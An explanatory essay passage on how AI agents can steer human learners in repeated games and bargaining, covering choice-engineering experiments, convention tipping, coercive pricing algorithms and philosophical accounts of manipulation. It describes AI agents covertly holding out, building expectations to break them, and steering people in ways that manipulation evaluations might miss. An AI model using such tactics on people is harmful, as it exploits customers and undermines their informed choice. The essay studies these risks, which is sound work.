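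The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward, and the adversary decided when each would pay in order to steer them toward a target option. People chose the target about 70% of the time. In the second, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary increased their mistakes by almost a quarter by rearranging the symbols. In the third, people invested money with a trustee, played by the adversary, that decided how much to return. The adversary succeeded at either of two goals, keeping as much as possible for itself or making the two sides' earnings equal.

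The third task is the closest to bargaining, because both sides could gain and the trustee's returns affected later investments. As with the trained shaping algorithms, the result depended on the goal the designers set. In the first two tasks, the adversary had no income of its own to protect, unlike an AI holding out for 6 in the demand game, and it could arrange rewards or symbols in any way the rules allowed.

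### Choice engineering

A model of the learner is only useful if it is roughly right. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated learner that chose repeatedly between two options. The learner chose the target 64% of the time under a reward schedule designed with the correct model of the learner, 55% under a naive schedule that used no model, and 53% under a schedule designed with the wrong model.

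They proposed a competition to test whether mathematical models could influence people's choices better than rules of thumb from psychology. They call the model-based approach choice engineering. Each participant would make 100 choices between two options. The contestants' programs had to place exactly 25 one-cent rewards on each option, so neither option was better overall. The programs could decide only when the rewards appeared. Contestants in one track had to fix the schedule in advance, while programs in the other could react to each choice.

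The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful method in the task. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same competition in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, because their entry beat every other one without a mathematical model of learning. They had built it on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns.

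Their program first placed rewards on the target option in a simple pattern, with gaps that grew from one round to four. If the participant tried the other option, the program stopped the pattern and resumed it only after the participant returned to the target. The program still had to place 25 rewards on the other option. It placed many of them in rounds when the participant was firmly committed to the target and would miss them, and left the rest for the end.

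People matched with this program chose the target in 69.8% of rounds, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.16). Two slightly different versions reached 70.4% and 69.2%, both about five percentage points above the best fixed schedule.

The difference between the two tracks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. The winning program responded to what people did, which a schedule fixed in advance couldn't do, however good the model behind it. A fairer comparison would test a model-based program against a rule of thumb, with both free to react. For steering people, reacting to them may matter more than modeling how they learn. Like the third machine in the cursor experiments, the winning program made its own behavior depend on the person's, which made straying unattractive.

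The program also benefited when participants stuck to the target, because it could then hide more rewards in the option they rarely tried. When they did try that option, they often found nothing, which seemed to confirm that they had been right to avoid it. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 of the 50 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6. Choosing at random would have yielded about 25.

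The same thing could happen to someone who gave up on an even split years ago. If they never demand 5 anymore, they won't notice when the company replaces its pricing agent with one that would accept it. (The program's influence on any one participant lasted only 100 choices, with cents at stake, so this comparison is about the mechanism and says little about how strong it would be.)

### Are people really the slow side?

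In the cursor task, the machine could update 60 times a second and was clearly faster than the person. Other machines also learn about people quickly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a controller shared a physical tracking task with ten people and estimated how much each cared about staying on target. When a person was actively trying, the estimate leveled off within about 15 seconds.

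People can take a long time to work out how a machine plays. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes experiments by Brockbank and colleagues in which people played against computers that followed regular patterns. People differed widely in how well they exploited the various patterns, and typically gained no visible advantage until they had played tens of rounds.

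However, the AI agents that people are likely to bargain with are built on language models, which can answer in seconds without changing their behavior much from one round to the next. The few direct comparisons with people have produced conflicting results about whether people or models adapt faster.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had people and language models each play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that switched strategy partway through. According to their results table, the best-performing model took 3.7 rounds to recover from the switch, while people took 5.4. The model also earned more per round afterward, with 4.01 points compared with 3.76 for people.

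This is weak evidence because only ten people took part and the paper contradicts itself. In the introduction, the models adapt more slowly than people, which contradicts the abstract and the table. Its stated conclusion is that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the cooperation rates in the table are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. At most, the results suggest that the gap, if it exists, is only a round or two, far smaller than in the cursor task.

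A larger study, *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026), points the other way. It used a simplified version of *The Mind*, a cooperative card game. Two players each hold some cards numbered from 1 to 100 and have to play them all in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. A partner who has waited ten seconds probably doesn't hold the next number up.

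Yang and colleagues paired 150 people and a range of AI models with five kinds of computer partner. Two waited half a second for each step between the last card played and their own lowest card. Two more treated the other player's silence as evidence and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each pair, one kept a fixed tempo and one adjusted its tempo to the other player's. The fifth played at random.

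The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, played the cards in order at least as well as people did. Their behavior, like people's, fit the Bayesian strategy best. But people adapted to their partner over the game's ten levels, and none of the models seemed to do so efficiently. The models' behavior also depended on how the prompt represented the passing of time.

The models' inflexibility may be partly due to their success, because a player who starts out well matched to a partner has less to gain by adapting. The two players in *The Mind* also want the same thing, and a model might track an opponent more closely if money depended on it. Still, the study covers newer models and many more people than the prisoner's dilemma comparison, and it measures adaptation to a partner directly.

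If the result carries over to bargaining, people would often adapt faster than the agent. An agent that opens every conversation with the same demands, and hardly changes them in response to the other person, is slow in the sense that matters for the Red King effect, even if it replies quickly. People would tend to accommodate it, and it would get good terms without any foresight, because its developer updates it every few months while its customers adjust within days. But an agent that doesn't notice how its partner is changing can't plan around that change. An agent that both adapts slowly and plans ahead would need another part of the system to track its partners' changes, such as a program that compares results across customers and revises the agent's instructions.

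People also differ in how strategically they learn. Griessinger and Coricelli report that more strategic learners perform better in competitive games, especially in roles that give them more influence over the opponent. The averages in all these studies therefore include some people who would be hard to lead and others who would be very easy to lead.

### How far this is from bargaining over a convention

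None of these experiments produced a convention in the strict sense. The cursor game has a single Nash equilibrium, so the person and the machine had no rival conventions to choose between. The outcome that favored the machine also lasted only as long as the machine kept reacting, whereas a 6-4 convention can last without that. If the machine had held its number at 0, the person's best position would have moved at once to about −0.13.

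The participants also had little opportunity to object. In the cursor and choice tasks they saw only their own results, so they couldn't tell whether the other side was doing better at their expense. Many students refused unfair divisions when playing against the extortion programs, but the cursor task showed people only a black bar, so they had no visible division to refuse. Chasnov and colleagues paid everyone in their cursor experiments the same $2 whatever the bar did. This makes it more impressive how closely participants followed their incentives, but gives little idea of how they would have behaved with something to lose.

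A closer test would have people play the demand game for real money, over many rounds, against agents that differ in only one respect at a time. One agent would best-respond quickly, another slowly, and a third would react as quickly as the first but choose its rule based on the behavior people settle into. At the end, the researchers could secretly replace the agent with one that accepts an even split and see whether the person still demands 4.

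The method that worked in the cursor task might well fail in such a test. In the cursor task, a slightly better rule always lowered the machine's cost slightly, so the machine could improve in small steps. In the demand game, an agent that always best-responds teaches the person to demand 6 and gets 4 itself. Suppose that when the person demands 6, the agent refuses 5% of the time by also demanding 6. The person's average from demanding 6 falls to 5.7, which is still more than the 5 they would get by demanding 5, so they don't change. The agent's average falls from 4 to 3.8, and an agent that judges its rule by results goes back to conceding.

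The refusals work only if the agent makes them in more than a sixth of those rounds. The person then does better to demand 5, and the agent's income jumps to 5. To raise its income to 6, the agent has to refuse an even split more than a fifth of the time. An agent that tests only small changes would never reach either threshold. It would have to test large changes, practice on simulated people first, or work out in advance that a loss now could change what the person demands later.

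## From one partner to a whole population (2018–2026)

In most of the calculations so far, a person's expectations came only from dealing with one AI agent. But many customs about prices and splits are common to a whole population. A customer who is used to even splits expects one from every seller, and can treat a single agent that demands 6 as an exception. In Ellison's model, a lone holdout in a settled crowd earned nothing while it held out. Whether AI agents can change a population's convention depends on how many of them act alike and whether people can tell them apart from everyone else.

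### How a minority tips a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

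In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group that had one more confederate.

Switching helps a person only if more than half of their partners use the new name. A quarter is still enough because people judge by a limited number of encounters, and some meet the confederates unusually often. Participants mostly chose whichever name had worked better in about their last 12 encounters. The table shows the results of applying that rule to a large group, assuming that people with a 6-6 record toss a coin and that everyone fills their memory with new encounters between updates.

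| Others using the new name | 20% confederates | 25% confederates |
|---|---|---|
| After one update | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| After two | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| After three | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| In the long run | 1.6% | Nearly everyone |

Each person who adopts the new name makes it slightly more common, which leads more people to adopt it. This process stalls almost immediately when 20% of the group are confederates, but never stalls at 25%. In Centola and colleagues' model, the critical share of confederates for large groups is about 24%. It is smaller if people remember fewer encounters, and stays well below half even if they remember more than 100.

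The researchers don't expect 25% to hold everywhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) finds in simulations that the critical share also depends on who meets whom. The naming game's players also didn't care which name won, whereas a customer who moves from 5 to 4 loses a unit in every deal.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) gave participants a stake in which norm prevailed. Their preferences gradually turned against an existing norm, but anyone who abandoned it was penalized for not conforming. A model that compared the benefit of abandoning the norm with the penalty correctly predicted what happened in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, which kept harmful norms in place.

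Among AI agents, the critical share varies far more. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested four language models on a similar game. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, except for one model that was tested with 48. Each agent picked one of two letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered its last few rounds. Once a population had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always played the other.

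The share of committed agents needed to flip a population ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on one of the letters switched to the other without any committed agents.

This bias came from how the agents handled mixed experience. Individually, they had no clear preference between the letters Q and M on their first move. But a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have revealed which convention their population would hold on to. These models are at least two years old, so the thresholds are probably a poor guide to current ones.

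### Many copies with one policy

Suppose customers in the demand game meet a different seller every round, can't tell the sellers apart, and keep a tally of every demand they face. If a share s of the sellers demands 6 and the rest demand 5, a customer who demands 5 earns 5(1 − s) on average, and one who demands 4 always earns 4. Customers therefore do better to switch from 5 to 4 once more than a fifth of the sellers demand 6.

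If everyone has played 5-5 for 100 rounds, the tally for 5 is 100 units ahead of the tally for 4. Each further round shrinks that lead by 5s − 1 units on average, so customers switch to 4 after about 100/(5s − 1) rounds. The holdouts forgo 5 units per round until then and gain 1 unit per round afterward.

| Sellers holding out | Rounds until customers give in | Rounds until holdouts break even |
|---|---|---|
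| All | 25 | 150 |
| 50% | 67 | 400 |
| 30% | 200 | 1,200 |
| 25% | 400 | 2,400 |
| 20% or fewer | Never | Never |

The first row matches the earlier hold-out calculation for one AI and one person. In the other rows, sellers who never held out collect 5 throughout the standoff and can raise their demand to 6 when it ends.

This gives independent sellers a strong reason to let others hold out for them. Suppose 30 of 100 sellers are holding out and one of them drops out. The standoff then lasts 222 rounds instead of 200, and the dropout earns 1,110 units in that time. If it had kept holding out, it would have earned nothing for 200 rounds and 6 units in each of the other 22, or about 130 in all. Every holdout has the same incentive to drop out, and if ten of them do, the customers never give in.

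A company that runs all 30 sellers with one model doesn't have this problem. Its policy determines whether all 30 hold out or none do, so the copies act as a single large player. The company bears the whole cost of holding out and collects most of what its sellers gain. Copies that work for different owners may also behave alike, because they share training, but each owner could then gain by instructing its copy to settle for 5.

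In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that copies of an AI model can pull a group in one direction without any plan to do so. They formed groups of 24 from people and copies of a Qwen model. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners each described the same abstract shape in one sentence, and the payoff depended on how similar the two descriptions were. Participants knew some partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

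With three agents, the agents moved toward the people's way of describing the shape more than the people moved toward theirs, though with so few agents the difference wasn't statistically significant. With eight or more agents, the people moved more. Agreement at the end was weakest with eight agents and stronger again with 18. The groups with 18 agents described the shape by listing triangles and squares, while groups led by people had described it as a sitting rabbit.

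The agents influenced the group because their descriptions resembled one another from the first round and changed less than the people's did, especially early on. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents to stick to their own wording, the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. A smaller model that couldn't keep its wording consistent had less influence.

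This fits the Red King effect, since the side that adjusted less determined the convention. But the evidence is weak. The researchers ran only one group per condition, so differences between conditions may come from the particular groups, and the group with 18 agents contained only six people.

All of this depends on customers being unable to tell the holdouts from other sellers. If customers can tell them apart, they will keep a separate tally for the company's agents. The company then needs no critical mass and only has to outlast each customer, as in the two-player game. But the resulting convention applies only between that company and its customers, who can still expect 5 elsewhere and take their business there.

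### When the learners also deal with each other

An AI that bargains separately with each customer is easy to analyze, because it can repeat the same demand to all of them. The theory changes when the learners' payoffs also depend on one another. A steering agent can nearly always secure its Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner, but D'Andrea (2022) showed in *Playing Against No-Regret Players* that this can fail when there are two learners.

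In a simple version of the problem, two suppliers earn nothing unless they choose the same technical standard. Both standards are equally good for them, but a platform earns 1 if they choose the second and 0 if they choose the first. If the suppliers start with the first, they have no regret, and neither has a reason to switch because it would no longer match the other. The platform therefore earns 0, even though its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the suppliers respond in the way that is best for it.

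D'Andrea's other example drops that optimistic assumption. The two learners again do better when they match, and the steering agent earns 0 when they do. It earns 1 for one kind of mismatch and loses 1 for the other. Even if the learners respond in the way that is worst for the agent, its Stackelberg value is 0. But the learners can repeat a three-round cycle of two different matches followed by the mismatch in which the agent loses 1, so the agent averages −1/3 per round.

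Neither learner has any swap regret in this cycle. Their shared history coordinates them as a traffic light coordinates drivers, a pattern game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea proved that the agent can still guarantee itself a lower payoff, the most it can get by committing to a fixed strategy if the learners then settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

Such coordination can also help the steering agent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers using pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner sees everyone's data and sets the rules. The sellers' algorithms are jointly non-manipulable if the owner, whatever its goal, can't do better by changing its behavior over time than by committing to one fixed strategy. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when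 it has low swap regret, but several learners that each have low swap regret can still be manipulable as a group.

The sellers could solve the problem by sharing a secret source of random numbers and acting as one learner, but competitors may not trust each other that much, and regulators may object. Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that protect the group without that shared source. The learners must all follow the scheme, know one another's payoffs, and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No fast general method for that computation is known, and Collina and colleagues prove that any algorithms with both no regret and joint protection run into the same difficulty, so a group of learners is much harder to protect than one.

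A third party can also steer learners with money. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) studies a mediator that watches a game and pays players according to what they do. The mediator offers a small reward for the desired action and promises compensation if other players' behavior makes that action a bad choice, so the desired action is best whatever the others do. Once everyone has adopted it, the mediator owes no compensation.

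Suppose two populations of learners are stuck in a 6-4 convention and a consumer organization wants an even split. It promises anyone who demands 5 a top-up of slightly more than 4 if the other side demanded 6, and slightly more than 1 if the other side demanded 4. Demanding 5 is then the best choice whatever the other side demands. Once both sides have learned to demand 5, the organization owes nothing.

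In one-move games like this, the average payment needed shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds grows, so playing 16 times as many rounds cuts it by at least half. The total payment still has to grow, because a no-regret learner's total regret can keep growing as long as its average regret falls, and any fixed sum eventually becomes too small to influence it. The method also requires every player to be a no-regret learner. If an AI demanded 6 regardless, it would earn nothing and cost the organization more than 4 units in every deal, and the outcome would depend on which of them gave up first.

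### Firms with faster pricing algorithms

Pricing is the best-developed application of these ideas, because online sellers already differ in how quickly they react. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) used high-frequency data to show that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. MacKay and Brown also told the UK's competition authority in a letter that even sellers that buy software from the same provider may update prices at different rates.

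Suppose two firms sell similar products at no cost, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units.

| | Slower firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's price | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 4.00 | 32.0 | 4.00 | 32.0 |
| Faster firm best-responds | 4.29 | 32.1 | 4.07 | 33.2 |
| Faster firm commits to a rule | 7.70 | 18.5 | 5.80 | 47.0 |
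| The two collude | 6.00 | 36.0 | 6.00 | 36.0 |

In the second row, the slower firm knows that its rival will quickly undercut any price it sets. Cutting its price would win few customers, so it raises the price a little, and the faster firm follows partway. Both firms earn more and buyers pay more, but the faster firm gains more than the slower one. An earlier version of the paper finds that the faster firm also charges less and earns more than its rival whenever each firm's best response to a price increase is to raise its own price.

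The slower firm leads in the pricing game, as the slower side does in the demand game, but it gains less from leading. It commits to a high price, which is a concession because the follower can undercut it, whereas the leader in the demand game commits to being tough and the follower concedes.

The third row adds foresight. The faster firm commits to charging 5.80 if its rival charges 7.70, and to giving its product away otherwise. The rival could earn at most 18 against a price of zero, so it charges 7.70 and earns 18.5. Brown and MacKay, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), analyze similar rules whose commitments last several periods. The faster firm can raise prices by itself, even if its rival considers only short-run profit and can't collude. It can earn more than its share of the profits from collusion, and buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. In simulations,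 a rival using a learning rule quickly reached the coercive outcome.

So a fast firm gains modestly by reacting to its rival, and can gain much more by using a rule that anticipates the rival's response. As in the cursor experiments, the rule works by making the machine's behavior depend on what the other side chooses.

Steering doesn't always hurt the learner. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), two sellers compete and the one with the lower price makes the sale. One sets prices with a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other, knowing this, chooses a pricing policy. That policy can be as simple as drawing each price at random from a fixed distribution, without reacting to the learner.

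Suppose buyers will pay up to $1 and the product costs nothing to make. The steering seller sets its price at random, with a probability of 0.37/x that the price is above x dollars, for any x between 0.37 and 1. A learner that charges 50 cents makes the sale 74% of the time and earns 37 cents on average. If it charges just under $1, it makes the sale 37% of the time and again averages 37 cents. A slight change in the odds leads the learner to favor the highest price. The steering seller, whose own price is usually lower, then also earns about 37 cents per round.

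Buyers pay about 74 cents on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero. The learner shares equally in the gain and has little reason to change its algorithm. If both sellers instead use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices in this model fall to the competitive level, so buyers gain when neither seller plans around the other.

A person can also bring down high prices among AI agents. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models N sellers who start with AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium, possibly one with very high prices. One seller then switches to setting prices by hand, which the model represents as no-regret learning. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price drops to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the highest price buyers will accept. This limit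 is 33% with ten sellers and about 6% with 100.

This is because a no-regret seller always gets a certain share of the market's revenue, however many competitors it has. But since the agents' strategies were an equilibrium, the seller can't earn noticeably more than its AI agent did. With many sellers, a typical agent earned very little, so the market's total revenue after the switch must also be small, which benefits buyers but not the person who set prices by hand.

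If several people switch, the price falls further, to at most 9% of the maximum when five do. But this protection relies on the AI agents following strategies that weren't designed for human competitors. When Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan let the agents detect who had switched and adapt, prices could stay high regardless of the number of sellers.

### How people treat a partner they take for an AI

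Most of these models assume that learners respond only to payoffs, but people also respond to whether they think they are dealing with a human or an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analyzes data from 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. At least two of the three had to agree on how to split 12 points, and each group played ten rounds. The screen labeled every opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people.

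In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. When a player labeled human faced one opponent with each label, the average opening offer was 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players with the AI label were also left out of more agreements, but worse terms accounted for most of the gap, which didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so people who send an AI to bargain for them may earn less.

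Low opening offers are bad for an agent that adapts quickly, because it will give in first, as in O'Connor's models. The language models of 2024 would have made this problem worse. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in separate groups and found that the models made cautious offers that conceded a lot to the other side.

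An AI can still have an incentive to steer people when prejudice against AI bargainers gives it a bad start. Suppose a person has demanded 6 from an AI for 100 rounds and the AI has settled for 4. If the AI then holds out for 6, the person's tally favors demanding 4 after 50 rounds, twice as long as from an even split. But the AI forgoes only 4 units per round while it holds out and gains 2 per round afterward, so it breaks even after 150 rounds, the same as from an even split.

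In the three-player game, any two players can make a deal without the third, so an agent that holds out may get nothing while the others split everything. That risk might discourage an agent from holding out. Godazgar and colleagues didn't test this, since the players labeled as AI were real people who had no reason to bargain as a patient machine would.

The AI label also matters less in some settings. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in small groups where people saw only the group's combined result, the group's behavior predicted cooperation and the AI label did not. This kind of feedback hides who did what, so people cannot penalize an AI for its own conduct.

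Conversation can remove the penalty too. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84% after a single chat before each game. With chat in every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. That AI's goal was cooperation, which benefited both sides. Nobody has shown that people would be as receptive to an agent that politely announces it will never accept less than 6. If people believed the announcement, though, the agent could avoid the costly standoff.

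After the shape-describing game, Chen and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to adopt specific descriptions they had received. People were less willing when they thought a description came from an AI, but more willing when it was close to what the whole group was saying. The reluctance toward AI disappeared in the group with 18 agents and six people, where people had few human partners to agree with. But people in that group also agreed less with the final description.

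Labels could therefore make a population's convention harder to tip, because customers who know which sellers are AI agents can give in to those sellers and still insist on an even split with everyone else. This works only while enough of the other sellers are people, or agents that will settle for 5.

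## When steering a learner counts as manipulation

An AI agent that moves someone from an even split to a 6-4 convention changes that person's behavior for its own benefit. That alone doesn't make it manipulative, since an honest salesperson also does this. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about which influences between these two count as manipulation, and an agent that steers someone just by repeating a demand is hard to classify under most of their definitions.

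### What the main accounts require

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, you can see what they are doing and resist, so they aren't manipulating you. If they secretly agree to post articles about how fattening alcohol is, and you stay sober as a result, they have manipulated you, even though you are better off.

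An influence can count as open even if people don't fully understand it. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet knows roughly why it is there and how it works. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings to get smokers to take up drinking, the smoker would be wrong about their purpose, so the influence would be hidden.

Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) compares this account with its rivals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centered because whether an act counts as manipulation depends on what the influencer intends.

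Neither account handles nagging and peer pressure well, because people usually notice them and they don't clearly cause a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both kinds of manipulation by defining it as influence that works by causing a mistake. Under this definition, giving in to pressure against your better judgment is a mistake, just as holding a false belief is.

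For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four criteria:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
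- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

They don't combine these into one definition, because each criterion has problems. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, for instance, and what counts as harm depends on people's values.

### Four agents in a bargaining relationship

Suppose an AI announces before the first round that it will always demand 6, and then does so. The person knows what the AI is doing and correctly predicts its next demand, so neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would call this manipulation. It might be manipulation on a pressure account, because the person gives up 4 units by refusing, but then any shop with firm prices would be manipulative too. The philosopher Joel Rudinow avoided this problem by counting pressure as manipulation only if it plays on a weakness that the target supposedly can't resist.

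The announcement may still be coercive. For Susser and colleagues, that depends on the customer's alternatives. A customer who can get 5 from another seller isn't being coerced, but one who can get an essential medicine only from this seller may be. Carroll and colleagues instead call influence coercion whenever people are aware of it and don't assent. By that standard, an AI coerces any customer who accepts 4 under protest, which would make a lot of ordinary haggling coercive.

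The announcement also has to be true. If the AI would settle for 5 after 40 rounds of refusal, saying it never will is deception, which Susser et al. and Carroll et al. both treat as a form of manipulation.

The accounts differ more over an AI that holds out for 6 without explaining why. The customer sees its demands but isn't told its plan. A customer who recognizes this as tough bargaining understands the influence about as well as the smoker understands the warning. Another customer may mistake the demands for a fixed price list and adapt without realizing the AI is trying to change their behavior. So if the AI intends to hide its plan, the same conduct can manipulate one customer and not another.

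On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the AI is manipulating the person depends on what it wants them to believe. In the theory of reputation, an ordinary player gains by imitating a player who can never settle. An AI that could settle but tries to seem as if it can't is aiming at a false belief. But the person doesn't have to believe this to give in. The person with the tally gives in simply because of the record of 6s. If the AI only wants the person to expect more 6s, and keeps demanding 6, the belief is true and the account doesn't count this as manipulation.

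Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested that influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. Holding out silently doesn't meet this condition, because the person would give in sooner if they knew the AI's plan. By this test, it looks more like hard bargaining, provided that the AI really won't settle.

An AI that builds an expectation in order to break it does depend on the person's ignorance. Suppose a customer can get 5 from another seller. The AI demands only 4 for 50 rounds, so the customer collects 6 each time and closes the account with the other seller. The AI then demands 6, leaving the customer 4. The AI's influence is hidden and relies on the customer's false expectation that the low demands will continue. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, includes a similar tactic among its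 15 strategies, in which the manipulator lowers people's vigilance with an apparent concession while pursuing a hidden goal.

The harm is harder to establish. The customer gains 1 unit per round for the first 50 rounds, compared with getting 5 elsewhere. If the customer gives in immediately afterward, they lose 1 unit per round and fall behind only after round 100. An auditor who checked after 80 rounds would find the customer 20 units ahead. Measuring harm requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Here, the customer is harmed only if the other seller would have stayed in business and kept offering 5.

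The last agent steers both sides to an outcome they prefer, as the language-model shaper did when it led its partner to hunt the stag. If the partner doesn't know about the steering, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, as with the articles about alcohol. On Noggle's account, it would not be manipulation, because the partner ends up correctly believing that the other player will hunt the stag.

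The table applies these accounts, along with a strict version of the criteria that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which requires all four.

| Account | Announces 6 and means it | Holds out silently | Builds an expectation to break it | Steers to a better outcome for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Depends on what the person understands | Yes | Yes, if hidden |
| Faulty state of mind (1996) | No | Only if it aims at a false belief | Yes | No, if the resulting beliefs are true |
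| Pressure | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, once the customer has no alternative | No |
| All four criteria | No | Only if covert | Yes, if the customer ends up worse off | No |

Whether an act is manipulation is a separate question from whether it is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by AI, makes this distinction and considers whether the influence benefits the user only when answering the second question. A common view in philosophy is that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree but that other considerations can outweigh this. Secretly steering someone toward hunting the stag might then be justified, but only if openness wouldn't work as well. The secrecy is hard to defend in Stag Hunt because openness usually would work as well. A partner who believes the AI's announcement that it will always hunt the stag does best to hunt it too.

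### Measuring manipulation by AI

Recent work on AI mostly treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that it is difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

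Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm. A manipulative process is harmful because it undermines people's reasoning, even if it fails to change their minds. Its outcome is also harmful if people act against their own interests. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

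In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and told it either to use particular manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed.

Such studies could easily miss an AI that steers people by repeating a number. The AI might use no manipulative language, and people's predictions of its next demand would become more accurate. A measure of outcomes could detect the steering, but only if the study lasted long enough for a convention to change. The minimum in the DeepMind studies was five exchanges in a single conversation, whereas the person with the tally took 25 rounds to give in.

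### A publicly known strategy as the boundary

Ahmadi and colleagues compare payoffs against a fixed, publicly known strategy to measure the deception bonus. The same benchmark could serve as a simpler test for manipulation. The AI that announces its demand of 6 would pass, and the one that builds an expectation in order to break it would fail. The test would not require knowing what either side was thinking.

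But an agent can change its behavior and still be open about it. A company that advertises a service as "free for 20 weeks, then €1 a week" changes its price partway through without deceiving anyone. Tit for tat also varies its moves, as did the rule the machine used in the cursor experiments to lead people to its ideal point. The test would be better if it allowed any publicly known rule, including one that changes over time or responds to the other side.

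Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that people understand it. A company could post the extortioner's four probabilities on its website, and hardly anyone would work out that the extortioner's surplus would be three times their own. Cass Sunstein has objected to the hidden-influence account because it is hard to say exactly what people must know. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar problem. If influence counted as hidden whenever people didn't know that an AI had produced it, all unlabeled AI content that influenced anyone would be manipulative.

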